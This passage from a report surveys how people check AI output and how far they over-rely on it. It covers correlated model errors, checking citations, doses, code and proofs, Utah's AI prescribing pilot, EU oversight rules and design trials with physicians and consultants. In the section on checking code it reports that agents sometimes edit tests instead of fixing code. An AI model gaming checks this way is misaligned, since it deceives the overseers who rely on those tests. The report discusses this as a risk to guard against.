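| 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 1 | 20.0% |

The middle rows use correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured among 15 models. They used probes, which read a model's internal activity, to judge whether it accepted true and false claims. The correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family, such as two sizes of Llama, and 0.26 between models from different families.

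Using a different family barely reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula helps explain this, because shared misses depend on each checker's accuracy as well as on how much their errors overlap. In the example above, a second checker that misses only 10% would reduce shared misses to 6.3% even at a correlation of 0.36, a bigger improvement than switching to a different family without changing the miss rate.

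### Can a model do the checking?

Running the same model again is the cheapest check and usually the least independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, such as how many piano tuners work in Chicago. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two runs of the same model and at 0.59 between two different models. At those correlations, 30 runs of one model provide about as much information as 1.1 independent estimates, and 30 estimates from different models provide about as much as 1.65. Questions with extremely large or small answers inflated a related measure in the study, so the true correlations may be lower.

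Models also tend to favor their own answers when asked to check them. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small models answer questions about medical images and then judge those answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model was also more likely to accept its own errors than another model's.

Hiding the first answer didn't solve this. When the models answered again from scratch, they repeated the original error, or gave an answer compatible with it, 79% of the time. Even after five rounds of checking and revising, the models had corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of their initially wrong answers, depending on the set of questions.

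Checking an answer in a new conversation may still be better than checking it in the old one. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to fix an error in their own output but do fix the same error when a user presents it. The rate of this "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across the open models tested and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) therefore recommends reviewing a document in a separate session from the one that produced it. This takes almost no effort, but Jin and colleagues' models were already checking in a new conversation and still accepted most of their errors.

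Self-checking works better when it brings in new evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a model can catch its own mistake by looking up a source or recomputing a number for one specific claim. The source or calculation gives the model an independent check that it can't provide on its own.

Jin and colleagues tried something similar with images. They took two conflicting answers and had the model identify one difference between them that could be seen in the image, such as which side of the body an abnormality was on. The model then looked for that feature without seeing either answer. This exposed 24% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also made it reject 12% of the right ones.

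A different model is usually a better checker than the one that gave the answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They compared the share of right answers among those a checker accepted with the share among all the answers it saw. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right, and a checker accepts 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. About 85% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 15 points. If the checker accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the gain is 3 points.

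Gains from checking were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Stronger models were no better at improving their own answers, possibly because they already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs from the Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for older families.

These results seem to support using a second model more than Gorbett and colleagues' results do, but the tasks differed. Lu and colleagues' checkers read a full solution, so reasoning that resembled their own could sway them, while Gorbett and colleagues' models judged short claims separately. Using a checker from a different model family may therefore remove a model's preference for its own reasoning without filling the gaps in knowledge that both models share.

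Adding more models to a vote soon stops helping. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer from 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often outvoted. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

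*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have solved those problems. Using better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

A second model is therefore more useful for finding doubtful answers than for confirming good ones. If two models disagree about a filing deadline, a lawyer knows to look it up, but even if they agree, an important deadline still needs checking against the court's rules.

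A user can also look for contradictions by asking about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues use this method to detect shared errors without knowing the right answers. But a model that consistently gets the comparison backwards would still pass the test.

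### Checks for different kinds of output

A legal citation takes four steps to check, and a filing can pass the first and fail any of the others.

1. Confirm that the case exists by opening it in the court's records or a legal database. A mention in another judgment isn't enough, since judges name invented cases when they condemn them.
2. Find the quoted words in the decision and read the text around them. This step would have exposed the made-up quotations in the Delaware fee dispute.
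3. Decide whether the passage supports the claim. A model may present a losing party's argument as the court's ruling, and a keyword search won't reveal that.
4. Check that the case is still good law. A citator, a service that lists later decisions about a case, would have shown that the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey*.

The same steps work for a scientific paper, with a search for retractions and corrections as the fourth step. A paralegal or a program can do much of the first two steps, but the third needs someone who understands the subject. Lawyers' professional duties already require this work.

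The best way to check a figure is to recompute it from the original data with a calculator, spreadsheet or program. Checking only the arithmetic can miss a wrong input. If a drug's dose is 15 mg per kilogram and a child weighs 26 pounds, or about 12 kg, the right dose is about 180 mg. A model that misreads the weight as 26 kg will answer 390 mg, even though its multiplication is correct. The pharmacist has to check the weight against the chart and the dose per kilogram against a reference, as well as the multiplication.

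A doctor who asks a model for a second opinion should write down her own diagnosis before reading the model's answer. She should also not share her diagnosis with the model until it has answered, so that the second opinion is independent. If the two diagnoses differ, she can look for a finding that would distinguish between them, such as a blood test result that should be high in one disease and normal in the other.

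Independence is a stronger reason than test scores for doctors to write down their own answer before seeing the model's, since physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial scored slightly lower when they answered first. If a doctor hasn't recorded her own view, she can't tell afterwards whether the model changed her mind, and the hospital can't tell whether she checked the model's answer or just accepted it.

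A programmer can check code by running it. She should write some of the tests herself or take them from the specification, since a model that misunderstood the task may repeat the mistake in its tests. She should also keep those tests where an agent can't edit them, because agents sometimes change a test instead of fixing the code. Tests cover only the cases someone thought of, so a person still needs to read the code that handles passwords, payments or deletion.

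Mathematical proofs allow the most complete check. A proof-checking program such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, however the model found the proof. The mathematician still needs to confirm that the proof contains no unfinished steps or extra assumptions.

She also has to confirm that the formal statement means what she intended. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when the numbers are natural numbers, and 1 ÷ 0 as 0. A theorem stated without regard for these conventions may be true in Lean but differ from the one in the textbook. A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing, such as a claim about all numbers that are both even and odd. The proof checker can't catch these problems, but reading one definition closely takes far less time than checking a hundred pages of proof.

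### Does checking cost as much as doing the work?

Checking sometimes takes all the time that the model saved, as it did in the earlier example of a brief with 30 citations. In those cases, people who bought AI tools to save time have a reason to skip the checks that make the tools safe.

Many outputs are easier to check than to produce. Solving *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6 = 0 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 3 is a solution by substituting it: 27 − 54 + 33 − 6 = 0. Finding the right precedent among thousands of cases may take a day, but reading it may take only 20 minutes. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern when models did the checking, with the largest gains on mathematical and logical problems.

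Other outputs have no such shortcut. Jin and colleagues note that checking an answer about an image may mean solving the same visual problem again. For example, someone who doubts a model's count of the spots on a scan has to count them. Finding omissions takes just as much work, since a lawyer has to read an entire 80-page contract to know what a summary left out.

Whether the model is worth using for a task depends on the total cost. Let *W* be the cost of doing the work by hand, *g* the cost of getting the model's draft, and *r* the share of drafts that someone must redo. Using the model saves money when

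*g* + *c* + *rW* < *W*

If the work costs $600 by hand, a draft costs $20, a check costs $150 and one draft in ten needs redoing by hand, the total with the model is $230. If the check costs $500, the total is $580, and the firm saves only $20. Human drafts need checking too, so *W* should include that cost.

A user can often make an answer quicker to check by asking for it in a different form. Verification is faster when a summary includes exact quotations and page numbers, or when a spreadsheet has visible formulas instead of just a column of totals. If there still isn't time to check everything, the user should start with the checks that save the most per dollar spent. In the first table, the dose check saves $180 per dollar and the check on the older model's citation saves $6.

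### What an organization can do

Checking one answer can't show how often a system fails, but an organization can estimate that rate by checking a random sample of outputs. If it checks only the outputs that look suspicious, it will find many errors but overestimate *p*. Suppose it instead checks 100 outputs at random and finds three errors. The estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 8.5%. That range is wide, but even its lower end is above the break-even rate for the citations.

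Two reviewers who work separately can also estimate how many errors neither of them found. If one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 8 on both lists, the second reviewer found two-thirds of the first one's errors. Her 10 errors are then probably about two-thirds of the total, which makes 15. Together the reviewers found 14, so about one remains. This method assumes that their misses are independent, and its estimate is too low if both tend to overlook the same kind of error.

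Logs of the model's input, its output and later changes let auditors trace an error to its source. The organization should also record who checked each output and what that person did. "Checked by a junior lawyer" could mean that she read every cited decision or that she only looked up the case names. In *Mata*, a record of what LoDuca checked when he read the filing would have shown that nobody had checked the law.

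### Utah's prescribing pilot

An organization can start with a full check of every output and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah is testing this approach in medicine. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne.

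The pilot has three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, the system issues prescriptions itself and physicians review all of them afterwards. This stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. In the third stage, physicians review a sample every week.

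Accounts of the details differ. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company saying that two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage, and that the last stage uses a 10% sample each month.

The company can't relax the checks on its own. ABC News reports that each move to a new stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Physicians will also continue to review every case that involves a side effect or that the system refers to a human.

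Utah's contract with Nolla, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system and forbids it from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the system's output. Nolla has more reason to check because it would bear some of the loss from a bad prescription.

The checking rule supports this design for acne creams, where most errors do little harm and a doctor can correct them a week later. The safety targets are weaker evidence than they may seem. Even if a hundred patients had no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be 3%. Physicians who see the AI's prescription before judging it may also agree too readily, as the doctors in Madrid seem to have done, so an agreement rate of 95% could overstate how often the system is right. In the last stage, if the system wrote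 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five shared a fault, a random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time.

In Utah's earlier pilot, a system from the company Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions since January 2026. Healthesystems describes a similar schedule, with review beforehand for the first 250 patients, review afterward for the next 1,000, and then a monthly review of 5–10%. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that the system referred 28% of requests to physicians and that no patient safety incidents had occurred.

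Physicians agreed with 91% of Doctronic's renewal decisions, and agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review. So the second physician apparently sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. Some of the disagreement counted against the AI in such pilots may therefore come from differences between physicians.

The pilot was already in dispute when these results came out. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board sent a letter strongly recommending that the pilot be suspended. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed it, according to the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026).

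If an organization has relaxed its checks and the supplier then replaces the model, reviewers should return to checking every output until they have evidence about the new one. The earlier agreement rate was measured on the old model.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. The article also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on the output.

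The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses, including sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan, and serving as safety components of products such as surgical robots. A lawyer's or consultant's use of a chatbot to draft a document generally falls outside this category, so Article 14 would not have applied to most of the court cases described earlier.

The oversight duty is not yet in force. It was due to apply to uses such as recruitment and credit from August 2, 2026, but a new regulation has postponed this to December 2, 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. For AI built into regulated products, which include many medical devices, the date is now August 2028. The content of the duty hasn't changed. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a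 Frozen Problem* that the reform mostly provided more time.

Knowing about automation bias protects people only modestly. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, planted errors lowered physicians' accuracy even though the physicians had AI training. Article 14 requires more for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. But they can still make the same mistake if both see the system's match first.

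## Which training and design measures improve reliance?

A doctor or lawyer can know about automation bias and still not know which answer is wrong. Designers can try to help by changing what the software shows with each answer, or when it appears. These changes improve reliance if people reject more wrong advice without rejecting too much right advice.

### Warnings on every answer

A general disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" looks the same on right and wrong answers, so it can't help users tell them apart. It may still make them more cautious. For example, when a user and a model disagree, the user might adopt the model's answer 80% of the time without a disclaimer and 60% of the time with one, regardless of who is right.

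| Disagreements in which the model is right | Corrections lost | Errors avoided | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 8 | 2 | 6 more errors |
| 25 of 50 | 5 | 5 | None |
| 10 of 50 | 2 | 8 | 6 fewer errors |

General distrust of a good model does more harm than good unless it leads people to check the answer against a source. Kelley and colleagues found that most Americans already expect mistakes, so a disclaimer gives most people little new information. People who see the same warning on hundreds of good answers also have reason to stop reading it.

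The table also helps in judging experiments. Several of the experiments below were designed so that half of the AI's answers were wrong, so they understate the harm that distrust would do with a current model.

### The nudge trial

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning that changed from case to case. In this 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed patients from six vignettes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

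One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a percentage rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average confidence of three models from different families. The registration of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. It also specifies that the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green only if it was 100%, and orange in between.

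Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% average 75%, so the light is red. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 60% average 87%, so the light is orange, even though one model's rating is well below 85%.

Reviewers graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14.0 points. The nudge may therefore undo much of the harm, though the two trials used different models and the true effect could be small.

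The same physicians saw both parts of the nudge, so the trial can't show which part caused the gain. The traffic light is the more likely cause, since the benchmark figure was the same for every case. Testing this would require additional groups that saw only one part. The 7.6-point gain is also an average over all six cases, so it doesn't show how much came from rejecting wrong advice and how much from using correct advice.

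If all three models behind the rating make the same error, they can give a wrong diagnosis a green light, and a physician may then trust it more than she would have without the nudge. GPT-5.1 was also rating advice from the product it belongs to, and models tend to rate their own answers higher.

Planting the errors probably made the rating task easier for the models. The researchers chose those errors, so the rating models had no particular tendency to make them. In a clinic, the errors would come from ChatGPT, and other models might be prone to the same ones.

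### Saying "I'm not sure"

Most chatbots don't display a traffic light, but they can express doubt in words. Small differences in wording greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for the nearly synonymous "I'm pretty confident it's".

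In September 2023, researchers tested hedges on 404 US adults, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. They could also follow links or search the web.

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but..." on half of the answers | 72.8% |
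| "There is uncertainty, but..." on half of the answers | 67.9% |

The improvement with "I'm not sure" was statistically significant, but the smaller one with "There is uncertainty" was not. The researchers placed the hedges regardless of whether the answer was right, so a hedge was not evidence of an error. The hedges seem to have helped by prompting people to check the answers. Participants who saw "I'm not sure" said they had searched the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

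Within that group, a hedge raised accuracy from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the AI was right. These changes would raise overall accuracy if half of the AI's answers were wrong, but lower it by about two points if only one in ten were wrong. Hedges that match the model's internal confidence, as in Steyvers and colleagues' simulation, should do better because they would appear mostly on doubtful answers.

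### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and links to sources with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight trivia questions with two possible answers each, with help from "Theta", a fictional model whose answers came from GPT-4o. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong without help.

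The last two columns below show the average results for an AI that is right half the time, as Theta was, and for one that is right 90% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
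| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources were the only addition in the table that clearly reduced both overreliance and underreliance. But sources alone were best only for a poor model. If people react to a better model in the same way, showing both explanations and sources gives a higher average than sources alone once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time.

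Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People who click may be more careful anyway, so opening the sources may not explain the whole difference. Even those who clicked were usually wrong in these cases, although the sources were real and relevant.

People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70%, compared with 83% when it was consistent). For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, so the difference may partly reflect those questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find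 and highlight contradictions, but this would not help when a wrong answer has a consistent explanation.

Sources can also mislead experts. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from a system built on Llama 4 Scout, judged whether the cited sources supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

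Chanda and colleagues used the two reliance scores proposed by Schemmer and colleagues:

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted right advice after a wrong answer | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians usually abandoned their own correct one. Checking for support was still useful, because the system was right on 93% of the questions where most physician raters thought the citations supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. But the study didn't randomly assign physicians to see good or bad citations, so those who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. It also had no group that saw the answers without citations, so it can't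 show how much the citations added.

### The radiology trial

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared formats of explanation. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI, and the other radiologists saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain over no AI (95% interval) | Wrong advice followed |
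|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The last column covers cases where the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong. For the list, it counts radiologists who chose the first diagnosis.

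Step-by-step reasoning did best. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* attributes this to radiologists being able to follow the reasoning and spot its mistakes, and suggests that a list of five diagnoses discourages people from considering others.

The figures support the warning about lists better than the praise for reasoning. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when they saw step-by-step reasoning as when they saw only a diagnosis, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them catch errors. They did follow correct advice more often when its explanation contained a mistake (94% against 81%). GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists who saw that reasoning had better advice to follow.

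Step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct. It had no significant advantage in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, but that comparison excluded the cases where the format could matter most. A hospital has some reason to prefer step-by-step reasoning to a list, but less reason to expect it to protect against wrong diagnoses.

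Explanations help most when they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. The Brazil explanation meets that condition because anyone can compare 213 million with 430 million, but a fluent explanation of a rare disease may not.

### Making people wait or decide first

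Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they can accept an answer. Before they had AI, doctors used checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for this purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs on 199 US adults recruited online. Participants looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI, not a language model, gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately, while others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

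The three forcing designs reduced overreliance but left much of it. When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice chose the wrong ingredient it recommended 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the three forcing designs combined. They chose the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people in the forcing designs and 49% for people who had no AI.

Forcing helped on the quarter of questions where the advice was wrong, but it made almost no difference across all the questions. People got 57% of ingredients right with it and 56% without it. These averages imply that when the advice was right, people got about 67% right with forcing and 72% without it. This rough inference suggests that forcing somewhat reduced overreliance but increased underreliance.

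Forcing designs also take time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 scans would add 50 minutes to a radiologist's day. Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated these designs as more complex, and that those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. When the advice was wrong, forcing clearly improved performance on the full task only among people who enjoy demanding thinking (from 2% to 11%), though everyone got better at finding the right ingredient.

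Seeing advice before deciding can also help. The radiology researchers cite work on diagnostic software whose suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. The small difference in Everett and colleagues' trial was in the same direction. Deciding first protects a doctor's independent view, but it may also make her less willing to change it.

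Newer tests apply the idea to language models. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some about both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both kinds didn't help further and may have done harm. Participants nevertheless rated the questions about changing a step as more helpful.

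Forcing measures do not always help. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment with 373 people in which three such measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and warns of alert fatigue among physicians.

An extra step can even make people less careful. In an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for decisions such as buying a car. The half who first answered two questions about their preferences were more satisfied with the responses, but spent less time reviewing them and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement.

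Zheng and colleagues found that users were especially likely to miss a mistake on a subject the assistant had asked about. For example, if the assistant asks whether a user wants a professional to install a lock and then recommends one, the user may not notice that the appointment is too late. The study found no change in general trust, so a survey about trust would not have revealed the problem.

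User ratings are poor evidence that a design improves reliance. In *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 16 people edited a model's reasoning as a branching diagram. They reported more control and more confidence in their decisions, but those ratings don't show whether the decisions were better.

### Do results from quizzes apply to professionals?

Much of the clearest evidence comes from laypeople. This table compares how often they were right without and with each measure:

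| Measure | Task | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but..." | Medical quiz | 44% → 52% | 92% → 89% |
| Explanation | Trivia | 22% → 17% | 67% → 78% |
| Sources | Trivia | 22% → 32% | 67% → 73% |
| Waiting, deciding first or asking for advice | Meal photos | 8% → 27% | About 72% → 67% |

The participants knew little about the questions, had nothing serious at stake, and used the system for less than half an hour. A tax lawyer reading about tax law knows more about the subject, which helps her judge an explanation. She also has deadlines, and months of good answers from the same tool may have made her less watchful. These differences could make a measure work better or worse for her, so the percentages are a poor predictor of its effect on her work.

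The studies of physicians are closer to high-stakes work, but they used written questions or cases with no patient waiting. They show that design affects even experts. Radiologists usually followed the first diagnosis on a wrong list, and dermatologists gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Before buying a tool, a hospital could test its display on its own staff with both right and wrong advice, and count how often they accept the wrong advice and reject the right advice.

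### What training can do

AI literacy courses can teach people that models generate text, that citations may be false and that answers vary. It is less clear that these courses change how people respond to a plausible wrong answer. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that physicians in a study by Qazi and colleagues still did worse when given flawed advice, even after 20 hours of training.

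Training may still help. Cusacovich and colleagues cite work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they also receive training. But training left room for improvement in the nudge trial, which required at least ten hours of it in both groups and found that the nudge still added 7.6 points. Buçinca and colleagues conclude from earlier research on diagnosis that measures at the moment of decision improve accuracy more than teaching people about biases in advance.

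Practice with feedback seems more promising than a lecture because it shows people which wrong answers fooled them, but the evidence is mixed. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw their own errors didn't reliably become less confident in themselves. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants learned the result of every choice, yet many didn't settle on the best policy.

Neither experiment compared feedback with a course, so they don't show which works better. A direct test would assign some doctors to a lecture and others to practice cases with immediate feedback, then give both groups new cases with right and wrong advice. Both groups should be tested again some months later to see whether the effect lasts.

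The share of practice cases that contain model errors also matters. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, a doctor who practices on 50 typical cases will see about one error, which is too few to learn from. If half of the cases contain errors, she will get plenty of practice spotting them but may come to distrust a tool that is usually right. A trainer could start with many errors to teach what they look like, then finish with cases at the real error rate and count how often she rejects good advice.

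## Should a model be treated as a colleague with uneven competence?

Fortune (2026) reports that in a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of more than 1,200 professionals, nearly a third of managers in the US, Canada and the European Union framed AI as a teammate or employee. More than 20% listed AI agents on their organization charts. Describing AI this way encourages people to learn what a model does well, as they would with a new coworker. But a model's competence is uneven, so it can do well on one task and badly on another that looks equally hard to people.

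### The experiment that named the jagged frontier

Researchers often call this unevenness the "jagged frontier", a name that comes from an experiment with 758 BCG consultants. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran it in 2023 with GPT-4, the most capable model available at the time, and published it in 2026 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on writing prompts.

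About half of the consultants developed a new shoe in 18 steps, from brainstorming to a press release. The researchers checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do such work from simple prompts. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more steps, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher.

The other participants advised a fictional chief executive on which brand had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in the interview notes, though the spreadsheet seemed sufficient on its own. The researchers designed the case so that pasting the material into GPT-4 would not be enough to solve it.

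| Group | Right recommendation | Average time | Coherence of the memo (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompting course | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

On average, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated AI users' memos as more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendation was wrong. A manager who judged the memos by their writing would have missed the drop in accuracy. The prompting course may have lowered accuracy further, though the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

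The experiment shows that skilled people can fail to notice when a task is beyond the model. It can't show how often this happens at work, because it included only one such task, which the researchers chose so that GPT-4 would fail.

The boundary has also moved since 2023. Today's leading models fail few of the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam, and most of those failures involve images. A current model might well solve the brand case from a single prompt. A consultant who still avoids AI for case analysis because of this experiment may be following outdated advice.

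Later studies have found gains on other kinds of work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review, cites one in which 4,867 software developers completed 26% more tasks with AI, and junior developers gained the most. The BCG experiment had a similar pattern. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that AI users who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier exercise improved by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%. Part of that difference would probably have appeared without AI, because people who do badly on one exercise tend to score closer to the average on the next.

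### Three ways of working with GPT-4

The 244 consultants who had GPT-4 for the brand case could use it however they liked. In a December 2025 working paper, Randazzo and colleagues sorted them into three groups, using records of nearly 5,000 exchanges with the model. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI* describes the groups:

| Group | Share | Accuracy | Skill gained |
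|---|---|---|---|
| "Centaurs" kept control and used GPT-4 for selected tasks | 14% | Highest | Consulting |
| "Cyborgs" worked with GPT-4 throughout | 60% | Lower | Using AI |
| "Self-automators" handed the task over | 27% | Lower | Neither |

*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of working with GPT-4. One centaur asked it how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators pasted all the data into one or two prompts, and 44% of them submitted the result unchanged. Cyborgs questioned the model's output and asked it to check its work, but its confident defense of a wrong answer sometimes persuaded them to accept it.

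The consultants chose their own way of working, so the differences may reflect the people more than the method. Someone who is good at analysis may prefer to do it herself, and would have been right more often anyway. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to randomly assign people to each way of working.

There were also only about 34 centaurs. About 65% of all 244 consultants got the case right, so even if every centaur was right, about 60% of the others were too. Because 84.5% of consultants without AI were right, the centaurs' better results than other AI users don't show that selective use was better than no use. The findings on skills come from a single task and follow-up interviews, so they are weak evidence of lasting effects.

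### Do people and AI do better together?

A pair can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, tested for both by combining 370 results from 106 experiments. They used a measure called Hedges' *g*, which makes experiments with different scoring systems comparable. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is

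*g* = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the pair scored 2.3 points lower than the comparison.

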